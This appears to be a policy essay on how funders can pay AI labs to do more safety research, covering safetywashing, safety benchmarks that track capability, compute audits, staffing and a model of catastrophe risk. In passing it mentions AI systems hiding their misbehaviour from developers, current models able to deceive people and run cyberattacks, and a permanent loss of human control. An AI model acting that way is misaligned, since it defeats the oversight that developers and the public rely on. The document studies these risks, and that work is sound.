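The lab also gains 30 cents for every dollar of existing research it renames as safety research, whereas each dollar of additional safety research still costs it 70 cents. Companies do relabel spending when it pays. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a Chinese tax cut for companies whose R&D passed a threshold, and estimated that relabelled expenses made up 24.2 percent of the R&D those companies reported. Those were mostly administrative costs, which a tax inspector can learn to recognise. A lab would be relabelling one kind of AI research as another, and specialists disagree about where the line is.

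### Four ways to define safety research

A funder can define safety research by its purpose, its method, the team that does it or its measured results.

Gan, like Harding and Kirk-Giannini, judges whether work is safety research by its purpose. This is the most natural test, but a lab can state a safety purpose for almost any project. For example, better coding means fewer security holes, and a longer memory helps a model remember its instructions. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers have an incentive to describe their work as safety research to appeal to grantmakers, even when it mostly advances capability.

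A panel of experts could judge the purpose instead. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory did something similar when it counted papers that specialists would consider highly relevant to AI safety. It found that 5 percent of 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. Experts can catch the most obvious attempts to relabel other work as safety research. But the Observatory's count included topics such as bias, so a funder concerned only with catastrophes would have to give the panel a narrower scope.

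A list of approved methods is easier to check, since an auditor can read the code. But one method can serve very different purposes, as human-feedback training does. The meanings of terms also change. "Scalable oversight" originally meant supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully judge, but Ren and colleagues found that researchers increasingly used the term for feedback on each step of a model's reasoning and for improving the model's mathematics. A list also leaves out methods that nobody has invented yet.

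Defining safety research by team simplifies the accounts, because the funder pays for certain people and the computing power they use. But the lab can respond by moving people into the team. Ren and colleagues describe a related habit, "safety by association", in which work counts as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it.

The team definition can also miss a lot. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column in Mint, gives an estimate by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai that 373 people work full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The first three companies said the estimates were too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety was "not siloed into one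 function", which may well be true but leaves a funder with no team to pay. The estimate could also be too high in places, because Glass.ai included people on temporary fellowships and outsiders who report bugs for a reward.

If safety research is defined by measured results, a lab will find it harder to qualify by relabeling other work than under any other definition, because the label doesn't change a test score. However, a lab can raise some safety scores by making its models more capable.

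### When a safety score measures capability

Ren and colleagues examined this problem in 2024, using 26 chat models that included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. They worked in three steps.

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and medical knowledge, and put the scores on a common scale.
2. They found the weighted combination of these scores along which the models differed most, a technique called principal component analysis. This combination accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score.
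3. They ranked the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. It is 100 percent if the rankings match and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other.

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 percent as low. The table shows some of their results, and a higher safety score always means a safer model.

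| What the test rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering hard science questions, for research on oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
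| Behaving well in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A lab can raise its score on those by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. On benchmarks with a negative correlation, more capable models tended to do worse. These benchmarks suit a funder much better, because a lab can't pass them just by making its models more capable, as it would do anyway.

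Small choices in how to score a test can greatly change the result. For example, calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while another, the root mean squared calibration error, had a 20.1 percent correlation.

A model can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated. If one model is 90 percent confident in every answer and right 90 percent of the time, and another is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score adds a second term, which here is the chance of being right times the chance of being wrong. The first model therefore scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, and lower is better. A funder who paid for better Brier scores would mostly be paying for accuracy, which customers already pay for.

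One remedy is to pay only for safety gains beyond what capability gains predict. Suppose that models with 10 more points of capability usually score 6 points higher on a safety test. If a lab's new model gains 10 points of capability and 9 points of safety, the funder pays for 3 points. On a test where safety scores usually fall as capability rises, a lab could earn money just by keeping its score steady while its models became more capable.

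Researchers have tried similar corrections voluntarily, but Ren and colleagues found that later work tended to drop them. They also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting part of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison. But a funder can require the correction by contract and withhold payment if it is missing. The correction needs regular updating because the models in the 2024 analysis are far weaker than current ones, and a new training method can change how closely a safety score follows capability.

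### Which safety research has advanced capability

The correlations show which safety tests a lab can pass by doing capability research. To estimate g in the two-output model, a funder also needs to know how much a safety project advances capability, which the correlations don't measure. A low correlation doesn't rule out a large spillover. The evidence on spillovers comes mainly from individual cases.

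Training on feedback remains the clearest example of safety research that also advances capability. OpenAI's work on GPT-3 used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that it had also used reinforcement learning to train its R1 model, but mainly with automatic checks of whether answers to mathematics and coding problems were right. During training, an early version's score on a US high-school mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent. It is hard to say how much credit belongs to safety research. Alignment researchers had done much of the early work on applying reinforcement learning to language models, but the technique is older than those models and DeepSeek might have tried it anyway.

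Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has had at least one clear spillover into capability work. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Fu, Dao and colleagues used a test based on them to design H3, an alternative to the transformer architecture. Most language models still use transformers, so the practical effect on capability was probably small.

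Defences against jailbreaks seem to advance capability less. In 2025 Anthropic published a defence called constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the chatbot's answers. In automated tests they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also made the chatbot about 24 percent more expensive to run and slightly more likely to refuse ordinary requests. A lab has less commercial reason to do such work, so the work is a good candidate for a subsidy. It could still lead a lab to release a dangerous model sooner, which is the deployment objection.

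Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the safety research, is the hardest case to classify. An agent that can design and run alignment experiments can probably also run capability experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that automation may speed up capability research more than safety research, because safety is harder to measure. For example, if an AI system tries to hide its misbehaviour, its developers may not be able to tell whether it has become safer.

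They recommend that companies track the difference by testing AI systems' research skills and surveying staff. A funder could ask a lab for separate survey results from its safety and capability researchers. Until there is better evidence, paying for the computing power that agents use on particular safety projects seems wiser than paying to develop the agents.

These cases don't give an average value for g, but they suggest that feedback training and research agents deserve the most suspicion, and jailbreak defences and the removal of dangerous knowledge the least. The uncertainty also affects long commitments. In Gan's model, fixing a lab's safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm unless the work also advances capability.

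### Strong rewards for what a funder can measure

Even an accurate safety test covers only part of what a funder wants. Ren and colleagues left anomaly detection, transparency and hidden triggers in models out of their study because those areas had no well-established benchmarks. If the funder pays only for test scores, the lab has a reason to take people off work in those areas.

Holmström and Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Higher pay for a measurable task leads the worker to spend less time on the rest. In the usual example, bonuses for test results may lead teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity or creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, provided the worker has some motivation to do the job anyway.

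The two-output model from the previous section can illustrate the effect if the outputs are now measured safety work, such as better scores on a known set of jailbreaks, and unmeasured safety work, such as a search for dangers nobody has thought of. If they compete for the same staff with g at 0.5, a payment of $30 per unit of measured work adds 40 units of it and removes 20 units of unmeasured work. If each measured unit is worth $10 to outsiders and each unmeasured unit $25, outsiders gain $400 and lose $500. A small payment does harm whenever a unit of unmeasured work is worth more than 1/g times as much as a unit of measured work, or more than twice as much in this example.

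This limits how much a funder should rely on paying for results. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that an employer can either give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people or restrict what else the worker may do. A funder could therefore pay one team by results for jailbreak defences and give another a fixed budget for exploratory research, on the condition that its members do no product work. The second team would have no reason to aim for a score, but the funder would still need to check that it was doing safety research.

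### What labs can measure now

In September 2026 Anthropic published some of the figures such a check would need. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12 percent for research that AI carried out itself. The week ran from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

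Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Suppose that another 10 percent of the research compute served both aims equally. Counting half of it as safety would raise the safety share from 6 percent to 11 percent, and counting all of it would raise the share to 16 percent, even though the lab's work had not changed. A funder therefore needs to set the counting rule before it agrees on a baseline, and use the same rule afterwards.

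One week is also a short sample. The safety share will probably fall while a lab is training a large model and recover afterwards, so a lab that could choose the week could pick one with a high share. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports other limits that Anthropic acknowledged. Some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. Labs also have no standard method for making such measurements, so a funder can't yet compare one lab's share with another's.

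The company's accounts are less helpful. In its IPO filing, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A funder who pays according to the share that goes to safety needs to know this, though an investor may not.

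Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. As a rough illustration, if a lab with the same spending reclassified 1 percent of it, or $59 million, as safety work, a 30 percent subsidy would bring it nearly $18 million in six months.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

A promise to reserve computing power for safety is worth little if nobody outside the lab can check it. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team assigned to this work. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed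 sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

Outsiders couldn't have established this from anything OpenAI published. They didn't know how much compute the company had secured, what work would count, or how much the team should receive each year. Without a yearly schedule, OpenAI could have answered any early complaint by saying most of the compute was still to come.

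The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because "to date" tied it to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. Its share of the total would shrink as the company added compute. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be 2.5 percent of the total after three years.

The same weakness affects larger proposals. Gan notes that Bengio and others called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A lab could get much closer to that target by changing which work it counts. A funder who wants an earmark should write down the amount for each quarter, the work that qualifies, who will check, and what the lab must repay if it falls short.

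### How to audit the work

Compute logs are the natural place to start, because almost every experiment leaves a record. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a detailed design for verifying a slowdown in AI development, but most of it would also suit a funder.

Each lab would record the chip-hours of every job, along with its owner, the code and data it used, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. The lab would convert hours on different chips to a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. It might publish the totals every two weeks with an estimated error rate, and an outside auditor would verify them.

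Dean and Larsen count any work that advances capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule. It makes it much harder to relabel capability work as safety work, since a lab can't qualify by pointing to a safety benefit. But it also excludes valuable projects with a small capability effect, so it suits a funder who thinks faster capability progress does a lot of harm. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition and that many cases are unclear. They think the exact line matters little as long as labs can't use supposedly non-capability compute in ways that greatly advance capability.

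With extra safeguards, they think an audit could keep the error to about 6 percent even if labs were under strong pressure to cheat. That would be accurate enough to verify the slowdown in their example, in which capability research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, but not accurate enough for a funder of safety research. If the error is 6 percent of all compute, it is larger than all of Anthropic's safety work in the July week, which was 6 percent of research compute alone. A funder should therefore put most of the auditing effort into the projects the lab claims are safety research.

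Sampling makes these checks affordable. Dean and Larsen propose that labs publish descriptions of, for example, 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. An auditor could examine a similar sample of the projects that a funder pays for. If a tenth of the compute were going to capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one capability project about 96 percent of the time. If the share were 2 percent, the chance would be about 45 percent.

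The sample can reveal renaming but gives only a rough estimate of how much has happened. If the auditor rejected 12 of the 30 projects, the true share could plausibly be between about 25 and 58 percent.

The auditor also needs a penalty. Suppose a lab earns s for each dollar it renames, and must repay s and a fine of f if the auditor catches it. Renaming loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds

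s/(s + f)

With a 30 percent subsidy, the auditor would have to catch half of all renamed spending if the fine equaled the subsidy, but only a tenth if the fine were nine times the subsidy. If the definition is vague, however, large fines might lead an honest lab to avoid any project that an auditor could dispute. A funder could reduce this risk by ruling on doubtful projects before they begin.

Dean and Larsen recommend that labs publish their figures in documents where false statements have consequences. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and move to financial disclosures later. They note that executives might still lie and employees might misclassify work without the leadership knowing. A legal duty would at least give the chief executive and the board a reason to check the figures themselves.

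Records of how researchers spend their time can cover work that needs little computing. Chan and colleagues list time allocation and headcount among the metrics companies could track, and suggest that outside groups build the time-tracking software. No single metric is reliable, but comparing several can expose inconsistencies. If a lab claims 50 full-time safety researchers but most of their logged jobs contribute to the next commercial model, an auditor can investigate the discrepancy.

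Staff records will become less informative as AI does more of the research. Soni reports that by August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work, and that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Auditors will increasingly need the part of the compute log that links each agent's work to the person or program that started it.

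Publication gives the funder another check, because other specialists can judge whether a finding is new and what it is useful for. The funder could withhold part of the payment until the results are public. If a finding could speed up training, a confidential report to the auditor would be safer. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that companies share commercially sensitive figures only with auditors or government officials, and governments might publish totals for the industry.

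Outside review can work inside a lab, but the public may see little of it. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

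ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check but thought they were the right choice.

METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything, and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing evidence. A funder should insist on the same right for its auditor, and on access to the full evidence before any redaction. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They will verify safety practices and monitor figures such as the division of computing power. If the lab can't dismiss such evaluators for unwelcome findings, a funder could ask them to check its grant as well, which would cost less than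 building a separate audit.

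## Decide where the extra staff and compute come from

A grant increases the total amount of safety research only if it brings in more researchers or more computing power. An audit can confirm that a lab spent the grant on safety research, but not that the total grew. Experienced researchers are scarce, and labs order most of their chips long in advance, so a funder has to ask what the researchers would otherwise have worked on and what the chips would have been used for.

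### How much of the money becomes higher pay

Suppose a lab employs 100 safety researchers at $1 million a year each, and a funder wants it to employ 120. The lab has to offer higher pay to attract another 20, and will probably have to give the first 100 the same raise. The size of the raise depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage rise in the number of researchers for each 1 percent rise in pay.

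| Supply elasticity | New pay | Extra cost | Cost per added researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.10m | $31m | $1.6m |
| 1 | $1.20m | $44m | $2.2m |
| 0.5 | $1.44m | $73m | $3.6m |

With an elasticity of 1, $20 million of the $44 million goes to people who already worked there.

Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay, so extra funding can raise wages instead of adding research. Using US survey data on wages, the economist Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of research policy's effects could be 30 to 50 percent too high because they count these raises as research. If a tax credit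 adds 60 cents of research spending per dollar, as the earlier evidence suggested, the same correction would leave 40 to 46 cents of actual research.

The correction may be smaller at AI labs, because they spend most of their money on compute, according to Epoch AI research that Gan cites. But competition for the best researchers is intense. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. This is a rival's account of a few offers, so it is weak evidence about ordinary safety researchers. Still, many safety researchers could do capability work instead, so their pay depends partly on what capability teams offer. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow".

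Goolsbee also pointed out that higher wages make research more expensive for companies that receive no government money, so they do less of it. This may be partly a benefit for a funder of AI safety, because if safety grants make researchers more expensive, labs will hire fewer of them for capability work. But universities, non-profits and government institutes that study AI safety must then match the higher pay or lose staff.

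A funder can keep salaries from rising as much by expanding its grants slowly. It takes years to train a researcher, so a sudden grant mostly makes employers bid for the same people. A five-year commitment gives students and people in other fields a reason to train for the work.

### Hire from capability teams, universities or other fields

Capability teams are the quickest source of experienced people, who already know the lab's models and code. They are also large compared with the safety teams. By Glass.ai's disputed count of staff at four leading labs, moving 1 percent of non-safety employees into safety would enlarge the safety teams by 28 percent. Many non-safety employees work in areas such as sales, though, and couldn't make the move.

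Moving someone from capability to safety research can help outsiders in two ways, by adding safety research and by reducing capability research. Suppose a year of one person's safety research is worth $2 million to outsiders and a year of capability research does them $1 million of harm. The move is worth $3 million a year if the lab leaves the old post empty, but only $2 million if it finds an equally good replacement. A funder who wants the larger benefit should ask the lab to limit the size of its capability teams, or at least to report whom it hires to replace the people who move.

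Hiring from universities often relocates safety research instead of adding to it. If a professor would have done 60 percent as much safety research at a university as at the lab, only 40 percent of their work at the lab is additional. The move can also reduce the supply of new researchers, because the professor stops teaching. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) studied AI professors who left American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students at the universities they left founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The study measured start-ups, not safety research, but both need people with advanced training. A funder could avoid this loss by paying the lab to give professors access to its models and chips while they keep their university posts.

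Recruits from other fields, such as mathematics and computer security, add the most in the long run because no safety team loses them. But they need training from experienced researchers, who are already scarce. In the first year, a newcomer might do 40 percent as much as an experienced researcher and take up 30 percent of a mentor's time, a net gain of a tenth of a researcher. If the newcomer reaches 80 percent in the second year and needs only 10 percent of the mentor's time, the gain rises to seven tenths. A three-year grant for such recruits could therefore be very good value, though a one-year grant would be poor value.

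AI agents are another source of research labour, and they need chips instead of salaries. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* considers automated alignment research very important for this reason, but adds that the time available still matters even if AI systems do all the work. As agents do more of the research, a funder's main question becomes where the extra compute will come from.

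### Two sources of compute for safety

A lab can't quickly buy more chips for a new safety project. Anthropic says it gets most of its compute under multi-year commitments that it makes well before it needs the chips. In Gan's model, a lab's total compute therefore grows at a fixed rate, so extra compute for safety has to come from capability research or customers.

Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months, during which 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Total compute doubles every six months. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and Gan gives it a 75 percent chance at full speed. That figure comes from an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US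 frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, and Gan uses it as the top of a range that starts at 25 percent.

The model has four main parts.

1. Safety research builds knowledge, which reduces all later danger. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns from the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. A lab that almost triples its safety share, from 5 to 14.8 percent, therefore learns only about 36 percent faster.
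2. Some danger accumulates for as long as a model of a given capability is in use, because the model has repeated chances to misbehave. The rest comes from each advance in capability, however long the advance takes.
3. The speed of capability progress depends on the square root of the compute used for it. If the lab halves the share for capability research, progress slows to 71 percent of its former speed and the scenario ends 4.1 months later.
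4. The value of customers' services also depends on the square root of the compute they receive, so each further cut costs them more than the last.

A regulator then divides the compute to minimise the chance of catastrophe. The division may not deprive customers of more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or delay any capability by more than 12 months.

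If the lab takes the extra compute from customers, new capabilities still arrive on schedule, but customers have less compute until the period ends. If the lab takes it from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time before each new danger but also makes each danger last longer. With Gan's figures, the benefit of the extra research time outweighs the harm of the longer dangers, so a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces the danger 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers. This advantage would disappear if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as assumed.

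Slowing capability research hurts customers too, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will no longer need after the period ends.

### The 63.5 percent threshold

Which source is better depends on how much of the released compute customers could use. The table starts with a lab that gives 14.8 percent of its compute to safety, 35.2 percent to customers and 50 percent to capability research. It shows how moving one more percentage point to safety would change the risk of catastrophe, using Gan's results converted into points of risk.

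| Source of the extra point | Fall in risk, points | Services lost | Fall in risk per 1% of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.4 | 1.3% | 1.1 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the released compute | 1.7 | 2.1% | 0.8 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 1.7 | 1.2% | 1.5 |

If customers can use all of the released compute, their share jumps from 35.2 to 95 percent at the end of the period. The value of their services grows with the square root of their share, so it rises by 64 percent. Any delay then loses a lot of value, and taking compute from customers loses less than taking it from capability research. If customers can use none of the released compute, they only return to their original 45 percent, which raises the value by 13 percent. Delay loses little in that case, so capability research is the better source.

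The two sources cost the same if the value rises by 34 percent, which happens when the customer share reaches

35.2% × 1.343² ≈ 63.5%

The lab should therefore take the extra compute from customers if they could use more than 63.5 percent of its compute after capability research ends. If they could use only less than that, the lab should take some of the extra compute from capability research.

The threshold depends on several assumptions. A higher threshold favours taking compute from capability research, and if it is above 95 percent, capability research is the cheaper source regardless of what customers can use.

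| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Main scenario | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% |
| Service value depends on the fourth root of compute | 239.9% |

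Losing one percentage point slows capability research only slightly when its share is large. Extra time helps more than extra chips when most safety learning happens without dedicated compute. Each further point taken from customers hurts them more when they have already given up a lot. The threshold stays between about 60 and 64 percent whether the period lasts 9, 18 or 36 months.

How strongly progress depends on compute matters more. If progress grows much more slowly than the square root of compute, the threshold reaches 98.2 percent. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a reason to expect this dependence to be weak. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute may fall behind less than people expect.

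### Spend the safety compute early

Under the main assumptions, Gan finds that the timing of safety research matters more than the source of its compute. Giving safety a constant 14.8 percent of compute, taken from customers, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 57.7 percent. If the lab instead gives safety 25.8 percent at first and later returns to 5 percent, the chance falls to 52.1 percent, with the same total loss to customers. With twelve stages instead of two, the lab starts with more than a third of its compute on safety, and the chance falls to 51.0 percent.

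Letting the lab also cut capability research improves the best twelve-stage plan by at most another 0.9 points. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the plan that uses only customers' compute lowers it to about 14 percent.

Early safety research is more valuable because it reduces all the danger that follows. Customers also give up less, since the lab has fewer chips and weaker models at the start. But "early" refers to the level of capability, not the date. The two-stage plan switches when the lab has covered 30 percent of the capability range. Because progress speeds up so much, that point comes 12 months into the 18 by Gan's formula.

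The advice to spend early depends on how productive safety research becomes later. In the main scenario, better models make capability research ten times faster by the end for the same compute, but they don't speed up safety research. This seems too pessimistic about safety if AI agents will do much of the work. The AI Futures Project assumes the opposite and values time late in the process most, because more capable AI systems could help with alignment. By Gan's calculation, the safety share could rise relative to the customer share only if safety research became at least 3.16 times as productive over the period. A tenfold improvement, like the one for capability research, would meet that condition, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that the lab should wait.

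For a funder, the timing of a grant could therefore matter as much as its size. A $10 million grant now is probably better than the same grant after the next few models, unless there is good evidence that safety research will soon become much more productive.

### What labs' accounts suggest

Under the main scenario's assumptions, a lab gives up less by taking extra safety compute from capability research if that research uses more than 64 percent of its compute. Figures in Anthropic's IPO filing imply that uses other than serving paying customers took at least 62 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes from the 2026 figures that Anthropic should take the extra compute from capability research.

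The filing gives a second reason. Anthropic says demand has historically exceeded its available compute, so its customers already get less than they would buy. It also calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that Anthropic values using compute for research more than the revenue it could earn by selling that compute to customers. Part of that value comes from an advantage over rivals, which is worth less to the public than to Anthropic.

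However, the 73 percent also includes free users, internal use and some safety work. If these account for more than 9 points, capability research's share is below 64 percent and customers could be the cheaper source. Spending is also an imperfect measure of compute, because some chips cost more than others.

The best source of extra staff and compute can differ between labs and change within a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. A funder should therefore ask for recent figures on the compute used for free users, internal tools, safety research and capability research before deciding which of these uses should get less.

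### Unknown spillovers

A funder may have to agree on a safety share before anyone knows how well the research will work. Gan tests this situation with 13 versions of the model, which vary in how productive safety research is, how well its findings apply to stronger AI models, and whether the research advances capability. The regulator has to choose constant shares without knowing which version is true.

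In the ten versions without capability spillovers, not knowing raises catastrophe risk by at most 0.28 percentage points. In the other three, each unit of safety compute also advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute would. The largest increase in risk from not knowing is then 5.9 points in the main scenario, and between 7.2 and 10.7 points when Gan varies other assumptions, such as the lab's starting shares.

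Most of this is a missed opportunity. The spillover itself raises the chance of catastrophe only from about 58.1 to 58.7 percent when the extra safety compute is taken from customers. It also gives customers better models sooner, which makes up for some of the services they lose. A regulator who knew this could have achieved much more safety for the same overall loss to customers. In the two-output model, a spillover reduced the best payment for safety whenever faster capability did harm, but Gan's safety research is productive enough to be worth expanding despite the spillover.

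A funder could start with a modest safety share and agree to review it after six months, once there is some evidence of how much the work has advanced capability. It would be less urgent to review how productive the safety research was, at least within the range that Gan tests.

### How far to trust the model

The risk figures depend on certain judgments and are not forecasts. One is that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, which implies that safety research is quite productive. If the pause would reduce it only to 50 percent, the best twelve-stage plan that takes compute only from customers would leave a 58 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 51. The threshold depends much less on these judgments. It stays between about 62 and 65 percent when Gan changes the shape of the danger, and doesn't change with the chance of catastrophe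 at full speed.

The model also has only one lab. The 12-month limit on delays stands in for a rival, but it never responds the way a rival in a model of a race would. The lab has no motive of its own either, and divides its compute as the regulator orders.

A funder doesn't have that power, but may not need it for a small grant. A lab will already have divided its compute, like its budget, so that the last chip is worth about the same to it in safety research as in capability research. It should therefore charge little extra for a promise to take the first few chips from capability research. The promise becomes more expensive as the number of chips grows, because the lab has to give up increasingly valuable research.

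### Minimum shares for safety and customers

A government can instead require every lab to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety. The AI Futures Project suggests at least 25 percent for safety research and at least 70 percent for serving outside customers, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research.

Safety would gain 20 percentage points and customers 25 over their starting shares in Gan's scenario, all taken from capability research. By Gan's formulas, safety learning would be about 62 percent faster, and capability progress would slow to about 32 percent of its former speed. If the safety work also advanced capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, as the AI Futures Project assumes, capability progress would slow to about 45 percent of its former speed.

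The proposal avoids having to define safety research by counting anything a lab does with the safety compute, as long as the lab releases the results and the code. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Labs could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety non-profits.

A lab that has to publish its safety research might protect its secrets by keeping its best models and methods out of the experiments, which would make the results less relevant to the systems it uses. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let outside auditors approve others. The auditors would still make sure that the lab published any capability advance. But other labs could then use that advance, so a rule meant to discourage capability work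 could spread its results.

A minimum also doesn't guarantee good research. A lab could meet it by running large, repetitive experiments that use many chips and from which it learns little. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if labs spent it all on capability. The government would adjust the publication rules until the work seemed useful, and only then raise the minimum to around 25 percent. A pilot with a minimum of 5 to 20 percent could begin now.

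The customer minimum also has loopholes. A lab could serve an outside company that generates training data and sells it back, or train its next model on its customers' conversations. The proposal would ban both. If customer demand fell short of 70 percent of the compute, the lab might have to leave some of it idle.

A constant compute share also slows progress mostly at lower levels of capability, while the AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come later. In August it said its ideal was a limit on each company's total risk, as estimated by independent assessors. But it warned that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a hostile government could use a subjective test to punish a company it disliked. A compute share is easier to check and applies equally to every company.

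A commenter on the AI Futures Project's website objected that no US law explicitly mentions compute allocation, so passing one could take years. Others replied that Congress can act within days in an emergency. Until there is a law, a funder can write a minimum share of compute for safety research into a grant.

As Gan notes, the main US agreement on the subject, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, sets no amount of compute for safety research and doesn't specify whether it should be taken from customers or capability research. In the accord, six AI and chip companies committed to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment. Each company's staff check that its controls work, outside auditors review the controls, and a board committee oversees what they find.

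### Slow down to buy time

Some proposals focus on time instead of compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that labs should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study those problems directly.

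Amodei believes that if labs used an extra year or two to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time to run the labs more carefully, study what happens inside models and test them for longer. He opposes a complete halt.

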